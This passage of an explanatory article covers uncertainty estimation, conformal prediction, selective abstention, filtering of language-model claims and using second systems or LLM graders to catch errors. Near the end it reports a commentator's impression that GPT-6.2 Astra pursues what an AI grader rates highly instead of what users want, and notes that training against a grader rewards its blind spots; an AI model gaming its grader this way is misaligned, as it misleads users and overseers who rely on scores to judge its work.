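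One remedy is to reward members for disagreeing during training, but *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that this harms ensembles of large networks when it makes the individual members worse. Most of the members' predictions are already confident and correct, so the extra disagreement mainly affects right answers. *DICE* instead encourages members to reach the same answer using different cues. One classifier might use darkness and another the streaks of rain, so they would disagree about a photo of a dry night. This can work only if the training photos contain a usable second cue.

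### Agreement on a wrong answer

Networks sampled from $q$ can also agree with each other too much, because $q$ only approximates the posterior. Bayes by Backprop looks for the $q$ that minimises the divergence $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, P(w \mid D))$ from the true posterior. This divergence heavily penalises $q$ for including settings that the posterior makes improbable, but penalises it little for leaving out probable ones. If two very different groups of settings fit the data equally well, $q$ will tend to cover only one and miss the disagreement between them. Ensemble members that start from different settings can land in both groups, though five members are a small sample.

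A better approximation wouldn't help if the type of model is wrong. Suppose someone fits straight lines to data that follow a curve. With thousands of points, every line that fits well is almost the same line, so all of them might predict 10 at a place where the true average is 14. The disagreement is near zero, but the prediction is off by 4. If the noise around the curve has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is

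$$1 + (14 - 10)^2 = 17$$

A model that also learns how much the data vary around its predictions would report a variance of about 17 there, all of which the split would label aleatoric. A user would conclude that the quantity is inherently noisy, when a better type of model could remove most of the error. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) makes this criticism of such methods in general. It adds that many of them capture only the randomness in training and leave out the variation that would come from training on a different sample of data. The standard deep ensemble has this fault because its members are all trained on the same examples.

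*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 methods for this problem. Wizgall and colleagues paired real inputs with artificially generated answers, so they knew how uncertain a predictor should be. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible answers better than they tracked the full expected error, because they missed the predictor's bias, such as the 4 in the example above. Wizgall and colleagues accept that the spread is a reasonable approximation when this bias is small, but users usually can't check whether it is.

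### Can the two kinds be separated?

Several recent papers give reasons to doubt that the split works in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that estimates of the two kinds are often almost perfectly correlated. Aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, though in theory epistemic uncertainty is the kind that should reveal them. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), the epistemic part can vanish as networks grow larger. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects to the terms themselves because researchers use them for more than two concepts.

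Paplhám and colleagues reply that correlated estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't prove failure, because the true uncertainties may be correlated too. For example, a network may make most of its avoidable mistakes on ambiguous photos. They checked this on CIFAR-10 photos with labels from about fifty people each, and treated the spread of the labels as the true ambiguity. The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had a correlation of 0.87.

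Their other results are less encouraging for the methods. On two collections where the true quantities clearly differed, they measured how far each method fell short of the best possible decisions about which answers to reject. Combining a typical method's two estimates reduced this shortfall by only 4% on one collection and 9% on the other, compared with using the better estimate alone. They also ranked 14 methods on how well their epistemic estimates identified regret, and again on how well the methods detected unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.18 for regret in log loss, and between 0.22 and 0.53 for two other loss functions. A method that is good at one task may therefore be poor at the other.

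An unreliable split between the sources of uncertainty matters less to someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best rule for this purpose is to reject the answers with the highest total uncertainty, whatever its source. The remedy for the uncertainty, however, depends on its source. If a patient's result is uncertain because the network was trained on few cases like hers, a network trained on more of them might help, but if the scan itself is ambiguous, she would need a different test.

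## Can an error rate be guaranteed without trusting the model?

A network may give high scores to two diagnoses, and the patient may want to know how often neither is correct. Softmax values and ensembles can't reliably answer this because both can be badly overconfident. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how reliable the network's confidence is and measures this on cases with known answers. It then produces a list of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the late 1990s.

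### Ninety-nine scans and a cut-off

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, works with a network that developers have already trained. Imagine one that sorts scans into "healthy", "benign tumour" and "cancer". The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set, here 99 scans with known diagnoses that the network did not train on.
2. Give each scan a score for how badly its correct diagnosis fits. A simple choice is one minus the softmax value of that diagnosis.
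3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, which means a softmax value of at least 15%.

If the network gives a new patient 5% for "healthy", 62% for "benign tumour" and 33% for "cancer", her list contains the last two. A patient with 97% for "healthy" gets a list of one. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where

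$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a target of 10%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The same steps work when the answer is a quantity. The score can be the distance between the predicted and the true value, and the list becomes an interval. If a model predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg, and the 90th smallest error was 6 mmHg, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg.

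### Why the list contains the right answer nine times in ten

The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence $Z_1, \ldots, Z_m$ as exchangeable if shuffling it doesn't change its joint distribution, so that every order of the same cases is equally likely. This holds if all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, or a random sample from one pool of patients.

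Let $s_1, \ldots, s_{99}$ be the calibration scores and $s_{100}$ the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis, which nobody knows yet. Assume that no two scores are equal. The correct diagnosis is on her list exactly when $s_{100}$ is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other scores, and this happens exactly when $s_{100}$ ranks 90th or lower among all 100. Since every order is equally likely, $s_{100}$ has the same chance of holding each of the 100 ranks. Therefore

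$$\Pr[\text{correct diagnosis on the list}] = \frac{90}{100}$$

Statisticians call this probability "coverage". The proof doesn't rely on the network being accurate, so the result holds even for a bad network, though a bad network produces longer lists. If the network's scores were random numbers, each of the three diagnoses would have a 90% chance of making the list. The average list would then contain 2.7 of them, which is too many to be useful.

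The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the coverage for future patients varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

### Patients the average leaves out

Suppose 90% of patients have a common form of a disease and 10% a rare one, and the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the common cases but only 45% of the rare ones. Overall coverage is

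$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$$

so the method meets its target while failing most patients with the rare form. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a more extreme possibility, in which a doctor's predictions are wrong for every patient under 25 and more accurate than promised for everyone else.

Short lists can also include the correct answer less often than lists do on average. Suppose 80 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis, which is correct for 70 of them, and the other 20 get a list of all three possible diagnoses. Ninety of the 100 lists then include the correct diagnosis, but a single diagnosis is right only 87.5% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for lists of different lengths.

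Developers can guarantee 90% within each of several groups by calculating a separate cut-off for each one. They have to fix the groups without looking at the calibration scores, and each group needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for a 90% target. With only eight, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every diagnosis goes on the list.

A variant groups the cases by their correct diagnosis. The developers compare the score for "cancer" with a cut-off calculated from cancer patients only, and the score for "healthy" with one calculated from healthy people. They can then promise that "cancer" will be on the list for at least 90% of those who have it.

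### Why nobody can promise this for each individual

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like her. In symbols, she wants

$$\Pr[\,Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\,] \geq 1 - \alpha$$

for her own measurements $x$, where $Y$ is her outcome and $C(X)$ is the interval the method gives her. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the data if the measurements vary continuously.

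Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a patient with measurements $x$ and any outcome $y$, however absurd, such as a fall in blood pressure of 500 mmHg. They compare our world with a second one, which differs only in that a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of patients have exactly the measurements $x$ and the outcome $y$. The chance that a sample of $n$ cases includes any of these patients is at most $n\varepsilon$, so the data almost always look the same in both worlds. In the second world, practically everyone with measurements $x$ has the outcome $y$, so the method must include $y$ in their interval with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Since the method uses only the data, it must also include $y$ in our world with probability at least $1 - \alpha - n\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like and $y$ can be any number, the interval must be infinitely long with probability at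 least $1-\alpha$.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A method can do this trivially by covering 99.5% of all patients, because if it is wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, it is wrong for at most 5% of any such group. But intervals with 99.5% coverage are usually very wide, and they proved that no method that works for all distributions can do essentially better.

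Guarantees become possible again if the groups come from a simple enough collection, such as all groups of patients whose measurements lie within some distance of a given patient's. Even then, the obstacle remains if there are more than twice as many measurements per patient as labelled cases. Statisticians can also approach individual coverage as the data grow if they assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, which rules out the second world. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome of people with given measurements.

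### When new cases differ from the calibration set

The guarantee can fail badly when exchangeability does not hold, as Platzer's imaginary rain classifier, which learned to detect darkness, shows. Suppose its developers calibrate it on 99 photos from their collection of rainy nights and dry days. It gives every correct label a probability of at least 99%, so the cut-off is at most 0.01 and every list has one label. Coverage therefore equals the classifier's accuracy. In the earlier example, accuracy fell to 50% in use, so coverage would too, despite the 90% target.

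When only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can correct for it by weighting the calibration scores. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a system for MRI scans whose calibration set is half infants and half adults, although only 5% of the patients it is used on are infants. Each infant's score then gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the cut-off becomes the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. This restores the guarantee if the developers know the weights and the same scan implies the same chance of each disease in both settings. Weighting can't help with the dry nights, because the calibration set has none.

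For gradual changes there is a bound. Let $\varepsilon_i$ measure how far the distribution behind calibration case $i$ is from that of the new case, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, and let $\tilde w_i$ be the weight of case $i$ as a share of the total. Then

$$\text{coverage} \geq 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

With 99 equally weighted cases and a distance of 0.05 for each, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to about 80%. Nobody knows these distances exactly, so people give recent cases more weight and hope these resemble the next one. Angelopoulos and Bates tried this on temperature forecasts. Coverage recovered quickly after a sudden change in the data, but they could not calculate a formal bound. The approach depends on learning the true answers soon after each prediction, as forecasters do.

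### Declining to answer

A list of three diagnoses means the system can't determine which one is correct. Some systems make this explicit by abstaining, which means giving no answer or passing the case to a person.

The classic rule for when to abstain bears the name of C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost $d$, a number between 0 and 1. Answering with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the system should answer only if

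$$p \geq 1 - d$$

If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Applying this rule requires a trustworthy value of $p$ and a measure of how bad errors and abstentions are. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it would be hard to quantify the harm of an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

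They instead use a curve that shows, for every possible confidence threshold, the share of questions the system answers (the answer rate) and the error rate among those answers. Only the ranking of the answers by confidence affects the curve, so the confidence values don't have to be calibrated. On ImageNet, a network that answered the 60% of questions with the highest softmax values had an error rate of 10%. When Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked the answers by Monte Carlo dropout, the error rate at the same answer rate was over 20%. On two collections of smaller photos, the two rankings did equally well.

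To choose a threshold, one could read off the curve where the error rate falls to, say, 1%. But the curve comes from a finite sample, and the chosen point may look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore calculate an upper limit for the true error rate at each threshold they try. If the system answers $m$ of the labelled questions and gets $r$ of them wrong, the limit $b$ is the solution of

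$$\sum_{j=0}^{r} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta'$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $r$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta'$, the same calculation as for a run of clean tests. Their algorithm starts with a threshold in the middle. If $b$ is below the desired limit, the algorithm lowers the threshold so that the system answers more questions. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. With 5,000 labelled questions, it tries 13 thresholds, so it sets $\delta'$ to a thirteenth of 0.1% to keep the total chance of a false guarantee below 0.1%.

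They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5%, using half of some 10,000 labelled photos to choose the threshold and the other half to check it:

| Error limit | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The network could therefore avoid most of its errors by declining to classify about a fifth of the photos. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% while the network answered for almost 60% of the images, but an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

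This guarantee is closer to what Bob needs than a conformal list is, because it concerns the answers a user receives. It still assumes new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and the 1% is still an average.

### Dropping claims from a language model's answer

A conformal list requires a score for every possible answer. This is easy with three possible diagnoses, but a language model can write an unlimited number of texts. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to applying the classical methods.

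One solution is to sample several answers to the same question and keep those that score above a cut-off, chosen so that the set contains a correct answer with probability 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) has this goal. The user still has to pick from the set, and if more than 10% of questions have no correct answer among their samples, no cut-off can reach the target.

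Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced another solution in 2024, which is to remove doubtful claims from a single answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, explain the steps. A program splits each answer into short claims that someone can check separately, and scores how likely each claim is to be true. For the calibration questions, a person or another model marks which claims are true. The method then finds the highest score of any false claim in each calibration answer. If that claim is "she taught in Geneva", with a score of 0.7, the cut-off must be at least 0.7 to remove every false claim from the answer. The method sorts these highest scores, picks one as the cut-off by the usual formula, and deletes every claim in new answers that doesn't score above it. The probability that all remaining claims are true is then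 at least $1-\alpha$.

With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the formula gives $k = \lceil 31 \times 0.95 \rceil = 30$, so the cut-off is the highest score that any false claim received across the 30 answers. A single high-scoring false claim can therefore raise the cut-off enough to remove a large share of the true claims from every later answer.

### How much of the answer is left

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured this loss for GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B. Each model searched Wikipedia up to three times and then answered questions from three standard collections. These are the results at a 95% target:

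| Model | Questions | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38.7% | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% |

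Four of the six figures in the last column are below 95%, but this doesn't violate the guarantee, because an answer with no claims left counts as a success. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the success rate is

$$0.828 + 0.172 \times 0.891 \approx 0.98$$

where 0.828 is the share of empty answers. Out of 100 questions, about 83 get no answer, 15 get one in which every claim has support, and 2 get one with an unsupported claim. Without filtering, about 65 of the 100 answers were fully supported and 35 were not. The filter removed nearly all the faulty answers and about three quarters of the good ones.

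These percentages are rough because each collection had only 60 questions, which Rehman and Yeh split in 100 different ways into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Each model family also judged its own claims, so errors in those judgements would affect both the cut-off and the results. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by how closely they resembled the retrieved passages and how closely those passages matched the search query. These scores were crude, because a false claim on the right subject can resemble a passage about as much as a true one does, and better scores would leave more of each answer intact.

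In tests of open models on biographies, mathematics and search-engine questions, Chen and colleagues also found that strict targets left many answers empty. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim produced scores at least as good as those of language models asked for their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation. But the guarantee did not hold when the questions differed from the calibration questions or when distracting material was present. Chen and colleagues also point out that filtering can only delete claims, so the ones that remain may all be true and still not answer the question.

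A looser target keeps more of the text. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with answers about images, limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain. If every answer had 20 claims and exactly one was false, the answers would meet a 5% limit, although none would be free of errors. To make the original guarantee fairer, John Cherian and colleagues extended it to hold across different groups of prompts, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026).

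Deleting claims works badly for reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones. If the filter removes the third line of Bob's algebra solution, the fourth no longer follows from the lines that remain. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that graphs which claims depend on which, and keeps a step only together with the steps that support it. The guarantee then applies to the whole argument, but it requires a correct graph, which may not be available in practice.

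## Can a second system detect the first one's errors?

Chen and colleagues' experiments on filtering claims used a language model to write the answer and separate small models to judge whether a text supports a claim. Many other methods also leave the first system unchanged and add a second one to look for its mistakes. The second system may examine the input, the answer, or both. It can detect errors better than a confidence score if it uses information that the first system lacks or ignores, such as the fact that two labels can't both be right.

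### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some detectors check only whether the input resembles the training data, without using the answer, because networks often fail on inputs that don't resemble it. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

One way to do it is to measure distances inside the network. The layers before the last one turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, from which the last layer computes the scores. Developers run the training examples through the network and record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, together with a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary within classes. The detector then gives a new input with features $h$ its distance to the nearest class:

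$$d(h) = \min_c \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu_c)}$$

This is called the Mahalanobis distance. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. Suppose the network that distinguishes lemons from grapefruit by diameter was trained on grapefruit averaging 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A 22 cm football is 12 standard deviations away, so the detector rejects it even though softmax gives "grapefruit" a probability of 99.9999%. A 9 cm orange is only one standard deviation away, so the detector accepts it.

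Another way is to train a separate density model, which estimates how probable each input is, and to reject the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such a model can assign higher probability to unfamiliar inputs than to the kind it was trained on. They trained a density model on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and then gave it photos of house numbers. Encoding new CIFAR-10 photos took an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value, while the house numbers took only 2.39, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. Each photo has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per photo. A detector that rejected the least probable photos would therefore have rejected the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

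This happens because the input with the highest density can be very unlike typical inputs. Suppose a model treats a photo as 3,072 independent draws from a standard bell curve. The log of a photo's density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is close to 3,072 for nearly every photo drawn from the model, and zero for a uniformly grey one. The grey photo's density is therefore higher by a factor of about $e^{1536}$, yet in practice sampling from the model would never produce it. House-number photos vary less in their pixel values than CIFAR-10 photos, so they are closer to the grey one.

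Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the aim of such detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features for that task. An aeroplane may happen to have the features of a typical cat, and then neither the network's confidence nor a distance between features will reveal that it isn't a cat or a dog.

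Even a system that detected every unfamiliar input perfectly would miss some of the network's errors and flag some of its correct answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the network gets 40 of those wrong and 45 of the 900 familiar ones wrong. The detector flags the 100 unfamiliar inputs, 60 of which the network classified correctly, and misses 45 of the 85 errors. Similarly, in Paplhám and colleagues' comparison of uncertainty methods, the methods that were best at spotting unfamiliar inputs were often not the best at finding avoidable mistakes.

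### Rules learned from past mistakes

A detector that looks at the answer can use the network's record of mistakes. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, review one such method, called error detection and correction rules. They describe it as a form of metacognition, a term from developmental psychology for reasoning about one's own internal processes. The method uses logical rules to reason about a network from outside, and it doesn't need access to the weights.

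Their example is a network that labels cars with a make and a country. If it labels the same car "toyota" and "us", at least one label is wrong. A detection rule can blame the make:

$$\text{error}_{\text{toyota}}(X) \leftarrow \text{pred}_{\text{toyota}}(X) \land \text{cond}_{\text{us}}(X)$$

The rule treats the label "toyota" as an error if the network gives it to car $X$ and the condition "us" holds. People design the possible conditions, which can draw on knowledge of the subject, the network's other labels, or the output of other models. A program then uses labelled examples to choose which conditions to include. In one study, the program chose them to maximize precision (the share of "toyota" labels that are right) while limiting the loss of recall (the share of actual Toyotas that get the label).

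Shakarian and colleagues worked out exactly when a rule improves precision. Let $P$ be the precision before the rule, $q$ the share of "toyota" labels for which the condition holds, and $e$ the error rate among those. If the system discards all labels that meet the condition, the precision changes by

$$P_{\text{new}} - P = \frac{q}{1-q}\,\bigl(e - (1-P)\bigr)$$

Suppose the network outputs "toyota" 1,000 times and is right 900 times. The condition holds for 100 of these labels, of which 60 are wrong. Removing those 100 labels raises precision by 1/9 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 5.6 percentage points. A direct count gives the same result, since 860 of the remaining 900 labels are right. Precision improves whenever the network is wrong more often under the condition than overall. The proof doesn't require independence.

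That is a low bar, because a condition with an error rate of 11% would pass it here, even though the system would discard 89 correct labels for every 11 wrong ones. Discarding labels can also never raise recall. In the example, the system also discards 40 correct labels, so if the data contained 1,000 Toyotas, recall would fall from 90% to 86%.

The formula also applies only to the data on which someone measured $q$ and $e$. Shakarian and colleagues therefore look for conditions that keep detecting errors when the inputs change, and they propose contradictions between labels as clear examples. This seems a little too optimistic, because a contradiction proves that one of the two labels is wrong, wherever the data come from, but not which one. If new pictures confused the network about countries but not about makes, the rule would discard correct "toyota" labels.

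Correcting an error is harder than detecting it. Suppose that of the 100 flagged cars, 40 are Toyotas, 35 are Dodges and 25 are Fords. The flag is justified, because "toyota" is wrong 60% of the time. Yet "toyota" is still the best single guess, and a correction rule that changed all 100 labels to "dodge" would add five errors. Shakarian and colleagues prove a related limit. If the share of Dodges among the relabelled cars is no higher than the existing precision for "dodge", the correction can't improve that precision.

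Three studies from 2024 differ in how much correcting a model's errors helped. In one, on time series, rules that combined several models achieved higher recall than single models. Each model's doubtful labels were dropped, and the other models could fill some of the gaps. In the second, which classified movement tracks into five classes, correction helped recall less. The third, on images, used the learned rules to recover constraints on which labels can occur together. Retraining the network to satisfy these constraints improved its performance.

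### Handing uncertain parts to a rule-based parser

Unlike a detection rule, a symbolic system can sometimes do the same task as the network and provide a better answer. *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (Lin, Liu and Shang, 2023) combines a network with a symbolic system to turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. The graph for "The boy wants the girl to believe him" has nodes for the boy, the girl, the wanting and the believing, and edges that show who wants and who believes.

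Their network was a version of T5, a language model trained to write out the graph as a string of symbols. The symbolic system was ACE, a parser that uses a grammar of English that linguists developed over many years. ACE searches for a way to derive the sentence from the grammar and produces nothing if it can't find one.

Lin and colleagues first checked whether the two parsers fail in the same places. They set aside the graph pieces that the network predicted with almost complete confidence, which were most of them, and sorted the rest by confidence. In the group with the lowest confidence, the network got fewer than half of the pieces right, while ACE got more than 90% right. Low confidence from the network was therefore a good reason to consult ACE.

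The combined system doesn't switch from one parser to the other for a whole sentence. The network writes several candidate graphs, and a program merges them into one that contains all the alternatives. The program starts at the top and chooses among the candidates for each piece $v$ by the score

$$R(v) = \alpha \log p(v) + (1-\alpha)\log p_0(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the network's probability for the piece, given its parent. The second term favours pieces that also occur in ACE's graph, because their $\log p_0$ is 1 higher than that of other pieces. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the network's uncertainty rises.

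Suppose the network gives one candidate 60% and another 30%, and ACE's graph contains the second. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 for both, the first scores 0.3 × ln 0.6 = −0.15 and the second scores 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.34, so the program chooses ACE's candidate. If the network had instead given them 99% and 0.5%, with $\alpha$ at 0.9, the scores would be −0.01 and −4.67, and the program would choose the network's candidate. Because the program decides piece by piece, it can build a graph that neither parser produced.

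Across eight collections of text, seven of them unlike the training data, the combination's error was 35.26% lower than the network's and 35.60% lower than ACE's, so the two parsers must have been about equally good overall. Combining them helped because they made different mistakes. On certain rare constructions, the combination's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than the network's.

This approach needs a symbolic system that can do the task, and for many tasks there isn't one. For example, no grammar describes what a tumour looks like on a scan. The approach also needs the network to be unsure when it is wrong, because a mistake made with near-certainty stays in the graph whatever ACE found.

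### Models that grade other models

Language models can judge almost any text, so developers now use them to grade other models' answers. Some graders give the whole answer one score, and others grade each step of the reasoning.

Step-by-step grading has worked well in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared ways of choosing among 1,860 solutions that a model wrote for each of a set of competition problems. A grader trained on people's judgements of individual steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on whether final answers were correct and 70% for taking the most common answer. The people who labelled the steps had something definite to judge, because a mathematical step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't.

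Research proposals are much harder to grade. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had given scores at least two points apart.

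The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could explain, with the lowest at about 41%. Scores from other researchers, who had not taken part in the discussion, agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guesses has about a 4% chance of getting at least 55 of the 92 pairs (60%) right. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do that well roughly half the time. Better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability is that more reasoning raised its score from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version in which it scored one proposal at a time.

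Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at other tasks evidently doesn't make a model good at this kind of judging.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points, though order has no bearing on quality. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even when their instructions said not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right, which implies that it was usually wrong on these 18.

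What the test measures is also debatable. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the reference answers are the researchers' preferences, and the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals in the first round, or six minutes per proposal, plus an hour of discussion. A model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right, but someone using it as a grader would have no way of telling when.

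AI agents are starting to choose research projects as well as carry them out, and without a reliable filter they could spend a lot of effort on studies with flawed methods. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a larger test, SoundnessBench, from 1,099 real proposals.

### When the checker is a network too

The detector is often a neural network itself, whether it measures how familiar an input is, grades an answer, or reads another model's internal activations. Its output may therefore also be wrong. Any further network added to check the detector could be wrong too, so it might seem that nothing has been gained.

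But a checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. What matters is how much more often it approves right answers than wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{approved}]}{\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved}]} = \frac{\Pr[\text{right}]}{\Pr[\text{wrong}]} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{approved} \mid \text{right}]}{\Pr[\text{approved} \mid \text{wrong}]}$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of algebra questions right, so the odds that a given answer is correct are nine to one. If a grader approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies those odds by 4.5, to about 40 to one, and the chance of an error falls from 10% to 2.4%. Approval from a second, equally accurate grader would reduce that chance to about 0.5% if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. If the second grader approves exactly the same answers as the first, the chance of an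 error stays at 2.4%.

Whether a second system can detect the first one's errors depends largely on whether their errors are independent. ACE could help T5 because a grammar written by linguists has different weaknesses from a network trained on examples. A second network trained on Platzer's photos would probably also rely on darkness and confirm "raining" for every dry night. Humanity's First Exam showed that language models from different companies also share weaknesses, so one model may mark another's mistakes as correct.

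A checker can also succeed where the first system failed if checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, checking the factors of a large number is easier than finding them, and grading an algebra solution one line at a time is easier than producing it. Checking a diagnosis made from a scan may be no easier than making it, because a second network asked whether "cancer" is right has to look at the same image and decide whether it shows cancer.

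Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes a study in which Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet both write and evaluate proposals for machine learning research. Its proposals were competitive with those of human researchers, but its evaluations were less convincing.

A grader's errors matter more when it is used to choose among many answers. Suppose a model tries a hard question 100 times and gets it right twice, and the grader scores five persuasive wrong answers as highly as the two right ones. The grader has correctly rejected 93 of the 98 wrong answers, yet the answer it picks is right only two times in seven. Training a model to score well with a grader has a similar effect, because it rewards mistakes the grader misses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects something like this in GPT-6.2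 Astra. He writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one user's impression, not a measurement. If he is right, a high score from a similar grader would be weaker evidence that Astra's answers are correct than it would be for a model never trained against such a grader.

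Bob also has to find out that his grader approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. He can't learn this from another network unless he already knows how good that network is. Someone eventually has to compare verdicts with answers known to be right or wrong. The resulting rates are averages over those answers and may not hold for word problems like Bob's, just as the model's 90% may not. The only checkers that don't need this testing are those simple enough for people to prove that they never accept a wrong answer, and these are possible only for some kinds of question.

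## How is a language model's uncertainty measured?

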